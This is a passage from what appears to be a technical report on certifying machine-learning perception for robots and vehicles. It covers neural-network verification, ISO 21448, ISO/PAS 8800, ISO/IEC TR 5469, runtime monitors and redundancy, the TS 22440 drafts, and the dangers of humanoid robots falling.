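3. A verification tool calculates bounds. The first neuron's result must lie between 0.8 and 1.6, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1. This is below zero, so there is no proof yet. It isn't a counterexample either, because the first 0.8 occurs only at a brightness of 0.4 and the second only at 0.8.
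4. The tool splits the region and tries again. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1. Between 0.6 and 0.8, it is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both are above zero, which proves the property for every brightness in the region.

If the region had extended down to 0, the tool would have found a real counterexample, since the score at 0 is −0.1. A tool can also run out of time and return no answer.

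For a real image, the region contains too many possible images to test individually, but a single proof covers them all. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers. If each number can stay the same, rise by one level or fall by one level, there are 3<sup>8,112</sup> possible images, a number with 3,871 digits.

Proofs are hard to find because many neurons output zero below some point, so each can be "on" or "off", and a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns to consider. Research teams compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. These were three of the problems in the main track in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues:

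| Problem | Parameters | Input | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 numbers | Ranges of values for the aircraft's state |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 32 × 32 pixels | Small changes to pixels |
| Indoor objects seen by a robot (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 32 × 56 pixels | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |

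The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a much more refined version of the bounding and splitting above. Under the scoring that allowed for small rounding differences, it ranked first on all 16 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Each photograph had a time limit of 100 seconds. Two harder problems were closer to our company's needs. One used a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with images of 52 × 52 pixels. The other used an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include either one in the main track.

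Each 1280 × 720 pixel image from the robot's camera contains 900 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-100 photograph. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the camera moves 15 centimetres between images, which is 15,000 times the 0.01 mm in the table. Tools may well close part of this gap, and faster ones would let the company prove more properties about more images, but they would not solve the problem of unfamiliar objects.

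Suppose the company proves that its detector still finds a woman in a dark coat if every colour value in the image changes by one level out of 255. If she puts on a white coat, thousands of values change by 150 levels or more, so the proof doesn't cover the new image. It doesn't cover an image of a man carrying a mattress either. ISO/IEC states explicitly that local guarantees of this kind do not extend even to other samples in the same dataset. Proofs for 10,000 test images would therefore cover only tiny changes to each of those images.

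A global property, by contrast, holds for all possible inputs. Engineers can write one for aircraft collision avoidance because each input, such as a distance or a speed, means something by itself and has a known range. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually, and nobody can specify in pixel values which images contain a person. Such a specification would itself identify people, making the neural network largely unnecessary.

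Stability also does not imply correctness. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image, even one of an empty street, passes every stability test of this kind. If the detector misses a cyclist in a tested image, a tool might prove that it misses her for every input in the surrounding region. This is why ISO/IEC makes a stability criterion depend on prior information about the expected output.

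A certifier would also need to check whether the verification tool is reliable. Under the strictest scoring, Kaulen and colleagues list incorrect results, or results without a valid counterexample, for three of the seven tools, with 55 for one, 5 for another and 2 for the third. They also found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines round numbers differently. A property proved for a network on a workstation may therefore need to be checked again on the robot's own chip.

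Formal verification is still useful because it can show that sensor noise will not make the detector lose a person it has already found in a test, and a counterexample shows developers where the network is fragile. ISO/IEC requires a stability criterion to define the inputs, the outputs and the expected property, but the company, or the scheme it applies under, decides how large the regions are, which images to use and how many proofs are enough.

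### Situations nobody has thought of

Carmakers' main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a memory fault. But a detector can miss a pedestrian when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this other source of danger, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as limitations in perception, decision-making or specification.

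ISO 21448 divides situations into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For a pedestrian detector, the areas might contain the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the detector finds her | Engineers have found that low sun hides people from the camera |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a carnival costume, but the detector would recognise the person inside | Nobody has tested a man carrying a mattress, and the detector would miss him |

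Engineers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. For a known hazard such as low sun, they can add a sensor, retrain the network or keep the car off the road at that hour. They have to search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and test drives. Once they have found a case like the man with the mattress, it becomes a known hazard and they can work on it.

Testers can estimate how often a new type of situation will turn up, even though they can't count the types they haven't found. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good bases the estimate on the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose a team has recorded 50,000 encounters with pedestrians, and 25 types of encounter occur only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 25 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,000. This estimate holds only if future encounters come from the same mix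 of places and seasons. It also depends on how finely the team divides encounters into types, and it doesn't show how many of the new types are dangerous.

Certifiers of a delivery robot could use the same scheme, since nothing in the four areas is specific to cars. They could ask how often the company's tests still find something unexpected, which would be a better question than whether it has tested everything.

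### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 ISO's committee on road vehicles published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A committee can issue a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, before there is a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI parts of a vehicle. It also draws on SC 42's report on functional safety but does not use that report's technology classes directly.

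Carmakers start with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. They assign some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system and refine them into AI safety requirements specific enough for developers to work with. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), this step draws on the system's functional requirements, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation.

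In an invented example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour must stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 14 metres. If the detector has half a second to find the person and the brakes take another half second to respond, the car travels a further 14 metres before it starts to slow. The detector therefore needs to find a pedestrian 28 metres away within five images, the number it receives in half a second. A suitable AI safety requirement would limit how often it misses the same person in all five. Unlike a limit on the miss rate per image, this would deal directly with correlated misses.

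ISO does not set this limit. It states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low level of remaining risk, because uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, the central reasoning in a safety case. A project might claim that the detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000 encounters within the operational design domain, and support the claim with test results, an analysis of the dataset and records from the road. ISO's draft of August 2024 includes an example of such an argument for a network trained on labelled data, with separate support for its assumptions, inferences and evidence.

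*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap in this method. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. According to the paper, this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a delivery robot. To derive a miss rate from a tolerable number of injuries, the company has to know how often people step in front of the robot, how often another sensor prevents a collision, and how badly a collision would hurt them. An error in any of these figures carries over into the target.

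Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method offers some protection against weak arguments by requiring its users to look for and answer "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. An obvious defeater for the claim "The detector will see the person in at least one of ten images" is that the misses may not be independent. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the aim is confidence so strong that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is very demanding in an open environment, because the next unfamiliar object may provide such information.

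Under ISO/PAS 8800, work on the assurance argument continues after the car goes on sale. The standard has clauses on collecting data from the road, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and retraining and re-approving the AI. A certificate that refers to an assurance argument should therefore identify the version of the network the argument covers.

### Published applications

Several research groups have applied these documents to particular systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a program that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector could not leave out that standard, because it depends on such sensors. The 2026 paper on a holistic framework covers a task closer to perception, detecting whether an automated vehicle is inside its operational design domain.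 It shows how to derive AI safety requirements from the system requirements under ISO 21448. That helps a developer write a specification, but doesn't establish how often a detector misses people.

The closest match to our case is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Its developers published a complete safety case. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites it under the title "Ergo, SMIRK is safe". That conclusion applies only to SMIRK in the conditions its safety case describes. Another company could reuse the structure of the argument but would need its own evidence.

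*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) instead adds a monitor, FAME, that checks the AI's behaviour while the vehicle is running. Engineers write safety rules in a formal language, and the monitor logs any violation so that they can improve the network or the rules. The paper links these logs to the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 on monitoring in operation, and treats the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Such a monitor could detect that a pedestrian has vanished between two images, which is physically implausible. But if the camera is its only source of information, it cannot flag a pedestrian the detector never found.

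## ISO/IEC TR 5469: functional safety when a safety function uses machine learning

A monitor that stops a vehicle when its AI misbehaves performs a safety function. Engineers have designed safety functions since the late 1990s under IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard for all industries, which ISO 26262 adapts to cars. Both standards are older than most practical uses of neural networks in machines. In January 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, which surveys what changes when AI is part of a safety function, as BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) records. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints the text unchanged. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some of them forbid it.

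### How IEC 61508 works

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a machine could hurt people, how badly and how often, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. They then reduce every intolerable risk. Under IEC 61508, a safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and only then information for users. The maker of an autonomous forklift could lower its top speed, add a device that stops it and print a warning on its side. Of these measures, functional safety concerns the stopping device.

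A safety function puts or keeps a machine in a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while the machine triggers a protective stop automatically. A forklift is safe once it has stopped, but some robots are not.

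The engineers must also decide how reliable the protective stop must be. Suppose the maker accepts at most 0.0005 collisions with people per truck per year, or one in 2,000 years. It expects the truck's ordinary controls to fail to brake for a person 0.1 times a year, and each such failure is a demand on the protective stop.

collisions per year = demands per year × probability that the stop fails on demand

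With 0.1 demands a year, the stop may fail on at most 0.005 of them, or 1 in 200. IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The forklift's stop therefore needs SIL 2. These figures apply when demands come no more than once a year. In a warehouse where people cross the forklift's path every day, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

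The probabilities describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. Tests on many relays show how often they stick, so engineers can calculate the chance of failure and add a second relay if it is too high.

A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the machine can eliminate it. If a programmer enters a stopping distance of 0.2 metres instead of 2, every truck has the same defect, and a second computer running the same program would repeat the error. Nobody can calculate how many such mistakes a program contains, so IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers work, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers write down what the software must do, review the code and test each requirement. An assessor can then trace a requirement from the hazard analysis through the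 code to a test result.

### Learned behaviour has no specification to trace

Nobody has written down what a person looks like in pixels for a learned person detector. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification, so an assessor has no individual written requirements to trace. For example, the requirement to detect a crouching worker may exist only as a few hundred images among a million training images.

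Engineers also can't separate one part of a network's behaviour from another. In ordinary software, they try to give each hazard its own countermeasure and test each one separately. If the forklift maker adds 5,000 images of crouching workers and retrains the network, every parameter may change. The detector may get better at finding crouching workers but worse at finding people on ladders, so the maker has to repeat all its tests.

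Test coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. Programmers design some tests from the requirements and others from the structure of the code, and in ordinary software the two correspond fairly well. For example, the rule for reversing is in a few identifiable lines that a test can run. A neural network has no such lines for detecting crouching workers, and a single photograph usually runs every line of the program that evaluates it. Even 100% code coverage therefore shows almost nothing about which people the network detects.

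In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Rudy Belliardi (2026), secretary of IEC's committee on industrial automation, describes AI systems as probabilistic, with outputs that can change when the inputs stay the same, which makes risk difficult to quantify. This description fits AI agents better than a detector with fixed parameters. A detector that misses a worker in one image will normally miss her again in the same image, so its misses are systematic failures. These failures are so numerous and varied that engineers have to count them as if they were random. TR 5469 describes this statistical approach and notes its limits. The approach gives a confidence interval for the error rate but not a hard upper bound, and it assumes that the test data resemble what the machine will encounter in use.

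As a partial substitute for the missing specification, TR 5469 links the test data to the hazard analysis. For each hazard, such as a worker who crouches behind a pallet, testers check four things:

- the data include the hazard;
- they cover its reasonable variations;
- they contain enough different examples of each variation;
- the detector's results stay stable when the input varies as expected.

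For the variations, an annex suggests pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different features appears in at least one test scene. If a scene has ten features with five possible values each, there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen scenes can contain all of them, whereas testing every combination would take about 9.8 million scenes. But a detector that fails only when the light is dim, the floor is wet and the worker is crouching could still pass. For severe risks, the annex suggests covering triples or larger combinations.

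### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by its usage level and its technology class. The usage level depends on what the AI does for the safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example on a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A network detects a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making automatic decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
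| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stop program |
| B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps to write the lens check |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner changes how often the truck needs the stop |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A network counts stock on an isolated computer |

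The technology class depends on how engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand can qualify. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, the existing standards do not work, and engineers cannot identify other methods that do.

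Together, the level and the class give this table:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Existing risk reduction concepts can apply | Needs an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known at publication | Before use only |
| A2 | Existing concepts can apply | Needs an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known | Before use only |
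| B1 | Existing concepts can apply | Needs an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known | Before use only |
| B2 | Existing concepts can apply | Needs an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known | Before use only |
| C | Existing concepts can apply | Needs an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known | Before use only |
| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Can continue during use |

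For the Class II entries, engineers have to assemble the "appropriate set of requirements" themselves from existing standards and the literature that TR 5469 reviews. The Class III entries mean that in January 2024 the drafters knew of no properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough, even for a planner at level C.

Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The libraries that do a network's arithmetic are ordinary code, so they belong in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

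### The forklift in the table

If a conventional laser scanner measures the distance ahead and fixed software stops the truck when something is too close, the safety function contains no AI. The maker applies IEC 61508 as usual and doesn't need the table.

A learned person detector that triggers the stop is at level A1. It belongs in Class II if the maker can identify and justify methods for every property the detector needs, and otherwise in Class III. The reliability target stays the same, since TR 5469 states that the required level of functional safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI. If the detector misses 1 person in 100 for an entire encounter, the stop fails twice as often as the target of 1 in 200 allows, even with perfect brakes.

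Now suppose the maker keeps the scanner but lets a learned planner choose the truck's route and speed. TR 5469 uses this kind of case to illustrate level C, where an AI technique raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. With the old controls, each truck had 0.1 demands a year and 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 collisions a year. If the planner cuts corners and drives toward somebody once a year, each truck has 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 collisions a year, ten times as many. A fleet of 200 trucks would have one collision a year instead of one every ten years.

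The stop has not changed and would still pass all its own tests. But to bring the risk back down to 0.0005, it would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. A certifier who examined only the scanner and the brakes would miss this requirement.

A careful planner could instead reduce the number of demands on the safety function, and the maker might want to count that reduction in the risk calculation. A note to level C covers AI that adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk. If the calculation depends on the planner keeping demands at 0.1 a year, the planner's failure is critical, and an assessor could reasonably insist on level A1.

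Level D requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function, which is hard to achieve when people act on its output. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help plant operators understand the situation. The paper places the AI at level D because a separate emergency shutdown uses conventional logic. That seems right given how the two systems are wired, but if a false prediction reassures the operators and they leave a valve open, the shutdown system may have to act more often, just as the scanner does when the planner is bad. Level C seems the safer classification unless the designers can rule this out.

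### KAN's objection to the classes

KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, published *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* in 2022, while TR 5469 was still a draft. In it, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, valued the draft's material on AI risks and countermeasures but objected to its classification. They argued that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. They also argued that the features of the technology itself "play no role whatsoever" in the technology class, which depends only on compliance with present or future functional safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards failed to address AI.

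The criticism that the table leaves out risk is correct. A five-tonne forklift and a light trolley with a foam bumper get the same entry if both use the same detector to stop. This is a limited problem if engineers use the table together with IEC 61508, because the hazard analysis would still assign the forklift a higher integrity level, which its maker would have to meet.

The objection about the classes is harder to answer because an assessor cannot determine the class by examining the network. The class depends on whether the available methods are good enough, which the assessment is supposed to settle. One competent assessor could put a detector in Class II while another put it in Class III. Steimers and Bömer suggested that clause 8, which covers properties such as explainability and the complexity of the environment, would be a better basis.

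The published text of TR 5469 does not mention the criticism, but it partly addresses it. It calls the scheme an example, and a note describes the clause 8 factors as highly relevant to the classification. The definitions of the classes still refer to existing standards.

### Evidence for a Class II system

Engineers can assemble the evidence for a Class II system with what TR 5469 calls the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts (which includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, the engineers:

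1. choose the properties they want, such as robustness;
2. break each property down into specific topics;
3. find methods that address those topics;
4. derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

An overall argument must then show that these criteria agree with a general principle for accepting risk. For example, ALARP requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones.

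TR 5469 works through the example of a driverless warehouse truck similar to our forklift. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away each point is. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and sends a stop signal to the motor. The truck has other safety functions, including an emergency stop and a speed limit, but only the protective stop uses machine learning. The network is at level A1.

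In this design, the network has a narrower task than a person detector. When a worker is carrying a mattress, the network only needs to measure the distance to them, not recognise the person behind the mattress. It can still misjudge a glass door or a shiny floor.

Among the properties the example lists is verifiability, which raises four topics:

| Topic | Some of the suggested evidence |
|---|---|
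| How do testers assess the network's performance? | Measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences and datasets |
| How does this performance relate to existing standards for safety sensors? | Documents that trace the requirements of those standards to the network |
| How do testers know that their verification is accurate? | Independent review, statistical analysis, checks on the tools |
| When is verification complete? | Test plans and stopping criteria fixed in advance |

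The last row prevents a maker from stopping its tests as soon as it gets a good result. But the table contains no numbers, so a maker could satisfy the wording by deciding in advance to stop after 1,000 images.

In the example, the same analysis yields methods for each of the other properties, so the truck's network is Class II. A second example gives the same classification to a deep network that has to deal with pedestrians. There, two people label each image independently and a third also labels a random 10%, so an assessor can easily estimate how often the labels are wrong. Both examples support KAN's objection, because a network enters Class II once engineers have listed methods for it. Neither example shows whether those methods make the stop reliable enough for SIL 2.

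### Surroundings that nobody can fully describe

Functional safety assessment normally requires a specification complete enough to judge whether the system does everything it should. TR 5469 notes in clause 8.4 that AI often works in environments too complex for people to analyse and describe fully. A vague specification undermines even the idea of a tolerable level of safety, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification. The clause describes the result as "a new type of uncertainty beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments".

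The limitation acknowledged in TR 5469 is important for functional safety, though it applies less to a warehouse with trained staff and marked lanes than to a pavement. In both places, a certifier could find that a maker has followed every suggested method and still not know how the machine will react to something new. ISO 21448, which TR 5469 refers to, at least gives carmakers a way to search for such cases.

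After testing, the inputs can also move away from the training data, which makes performance worse. This data drift can come from a change of season, new lighting or a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical characteristics. If the forklift maker collected all its images in summer, the detector may do worse in December, when workers wear thick coats and hoods and the loading dock is dark by four o'clock.

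Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges how close a person may safely come to a machine. Suppose our forklift brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres a second, it needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres to stop. A network trained at that speed may learn that 0.8 metres is a safe distance. If the operator raises the speed to 2 metres a second, the truck needs 1 metre to stop, so the network's answer for the same camera image is now wrong.

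Engineers can monitor for drift and retrain the network, but each update raises its own safety questions, such as when the truck can safely install it and what happens if the installation fails. TR 5469 therefore recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. Because of drift, a certifier needs to record the date and conditions of each test as well as the software version, and has reason to repeat some tests during surveillance even if the maker has changed nothing.

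### Conventional protection around the AI

According to TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to relying only on better AI. Clause 10 describes three main arrangements, which engineers can combine.

**Supervision.** A conventional function limits what the AI may do. On our forklift, a scanner could measure the clear distance *d* ahead, and fixed software could cap the speed at the highest value from which the truck can still stop:

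*v*<sub>max</sub> = √(2*ad*)

If the truck brakes at a rate *a* of 2 metres per second squared, its speed cap is 4 metres per second at a clear distance of 4 metres, and 2 metres per second at 1 metre. (A real system would also allow for its reaction time.) The planner can choose any speed below the cap, but even a bad choice cannot make the truck exceed it. An assessor can check this short formula and the scanner with existing methods, without knowing the planner's parameters.

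A fixed cap of 1 metre a second would be simpler still, but it would slow the truck in an empty aisle. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI mimics the limiter and brings no benefit. It also notes that a machine does not respond instantly, so the supervisor has to act before the truck reaches a dangerous state. The formula allows for this by including the braking distance.

A human can also supervise the system, but this can add risk. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over because the automated car seems to be going too slowly.

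A monitor can check the AI's inputs, outputs or internal state and switch to a conventional function if it finds something abnormal, either by handing control to a simple backup controller or by turning the power off. Monitoring only the outputs may not be enough, because classifiers can be confident when they are wrong. Simple limits on the inputs are also unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. *Taming Silent Failures* argues that such a monitor supports certification even for the most demanding automotive functions, because it can detect the AI's failures and trigger the safe state.

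How much support a monitor gives depends on its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it catches. If a detector misses 1 person in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, 1 person in 1,000 remains unprotected. The 90% figure is hard to justify because the maker has to estimate how the monitor will perform on people and objects it has not been tested on.

**Redundancy.** Several learned models can do the same task and vote on the result. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 100 independently, both miss the same person only once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, both miss the same person about once in 900. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. In their slides on the 2022 draft, Egawa and Mariani presented redundancy as the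 choice when no safe limits or conventional backup are available. The final text unfortunately drops this ranking. I consider this a loss because an assessor can check a conventional supervisor much more easily than the independence of two networks.

Conventional protection also has limits. Many safety scanners measure a single horizontal plane near the floor, so they can miss an overhanging load, and they can't distinguish a worker from a wall. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to give AI a larger role in protection.

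In a 2026 example from NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for robots, an autonomous forklift loads a narrow trailer. The trailer is so tight that the forklift's onboard safety system mistakes the walls and cargo for obstacles and slows the forklift to a crawl or stops it. Cameras fixed to the building watch the loading area, and a machine-learning system checks their images for people. If it finds none and the forklift is inside the trailer, it mutes the onboard system. The onboard system comes back on if a worker enters or if a monitor detects unfamiliar images, a blocked camera or a lost connection. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept.

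This reverses the usual supervision, because a learned system now decides whether the conventional one is active. NVIDIA's description gives no usage level, but the learned system looks like A1 under the definitions in TR 5469, which lists muting among the safety functions of its example driverless truck. While the scanner is active, the stop in our example fails on 1 demand in 200. If the cameras overlook 1 in 20 of the workers who enter while it is muted, the scanner does not protect those workers, however reliable it is. The monitor helps when the images are unusual, but it may not flag an ordinary image in which the network misses a worker. NVIDIA claims higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors can provide alone. The throughput gain is easy to believe, but the safety claim depends on the cameras' miss rate, which NVIDIA's description does not include.

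NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks how other companies have built its safety products into their machines. The robot maker Agility is using the laboratory for an inspection against several standards and TR 5469 before Agility goes to an outside certifier. Inspectors can use TR 5469 as a checklist, but a machine cannot conform to it as it can to IEC 61508, because TR 5469 is a Technical Report.

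### The TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440 to supply the requirements missing from TR 5469. They first planned a single document but deleted that project on 6 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, a record from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. They registered part 1 of a new series the same day, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 1 is to contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples of application.

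The series covers the same subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a development tool. The main change is that part 1 would give assessors requirements to audit against. ISO/IEC describe its scope as covering requirements for processes, methods and architectures. ISO/IEC's original proposal also included general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. TR 5469 already cites research in which stickers on an object made a neural network misread it.

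The drafting group combines SC 42's experts on AI with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. Riccardo Mariani, who led the work on TR 5469, is also project leader for TS 22440 and head of industry safety at NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Riccardo Mariani*. Companies usually supply many of the experts who write technical standards, and few outsiders know the subject as well. But his position gives a company with products to certify a leading role in writing the requirements, so comments from accident insurers and safety authorities are more valuable.

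Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the aim of the work before a meeting in Sydney in October 2025 (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He said it was to bring functional safety management to AI developers, including control of requirements and versions and solid proof that the concept is valid. He contrasted this with people who "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves well. He also thought engineers who must now justify using AI in a safety function might one day have to justify leaving it out, if it would have prevented an accident.

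Requirements of this kind would help with the forklift's detector, because an assessor could refuse a certificate if the maker had no record of the detector's training data or had not linked its tests to the hazard analysis. Meeting the requirements would not by itself show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 200, and a Class III network would not become Class II unless somebody also found suitable methods.

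In May 2026, a month after ISO/IEC closed the comment period on part 3 of TS 22440, Belliardi listed all three parts as still in progress, together with a third edition of IEC 61508. In October, the paper on hydrogen dispersion still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. Belliardi also listed ISO/IEC 25223, a planned standard with guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. It may eventually help with the problem that clause 8.4 of TR 5469 leaves open.

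## Walking and general-purpose robots

Unlike a forklift, a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Humanoid robots on the market in 2025 averaged 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineers' association IEEE. A robot of that size could badly injure a child if it fell on one. Makers also want these robots to do whatever people ask of them, but existing robot standards are written for robots whose tasks an engineer knows beforehand.

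### What the existing standards assume

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the robot's maker and treats the robot as an incomplete machine because it has no tool or task yet. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is for the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a particular application. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. According to OEM Magazine, it makes functional safety requirements explicit and incorporates the rules for collaborative robots, which ISO had published separately as TS 15066.

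ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry and medicine. The 2014 edition is about personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial service robots and was in the final approval phase in mid-2026.

Both standards rely on a risk assessment, which requires a description of what the robot will do and where. If an arm unloads a press, the integrator can list who comes near it, from which side and how often, and then add a protective stop. For the most critical safety functions, ISO 10218 requires SIL 2 or its counterpart in the machinery standards, performance level d.

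If a robot arm has a reach of 1 metre and halts within half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensors have to detect them at 1.8 metres. Once the arm has stopped, the person can safely stand beside it.

### What happens when the power goes off

A stiff upright rod that topples from rest is a rough model of a robot that loses power. Its top reaches the floor at a speed of

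*v* = √(3*gL*)

where *L* is its length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of 1.63 metres, that is 6.9 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If the rod starts with a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot bends at the hips and knees, which changes both figures, but a bystander still has very little time to move. Brakes don't solve the problem either. Locked joints are a normal safe state for a fixed arm, but they make a humanoid behave more like the rod.

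Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, once used an external safety controller, and when communication with the robot failed, the robot fell, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

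This is better, but a controlled halt needs a working battery, motors and balance software, any of which may have just failed. The IEEE group gives an example scale for how robots could respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column adds a weakness of each response.

| Level | Response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | The robot collapses in whatever direction it was leaning |
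| 1 | Applies brakes | The robot can topple with stiff joints |
| 2 | Curls up, regardless of what is nearby | It may curl up on somebody's foot |
| 3 | Looks around, then plans a way to a safe state | It may overlook a person, and needs reserve power if the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure cannot endanger anyone nearby | This restricts where and how it can work |

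### Balance as a safety function

Engineers can calculate where a robot must put its foot to stay upright after a push. In a simple model, this "capture point" lies at a distance

*x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

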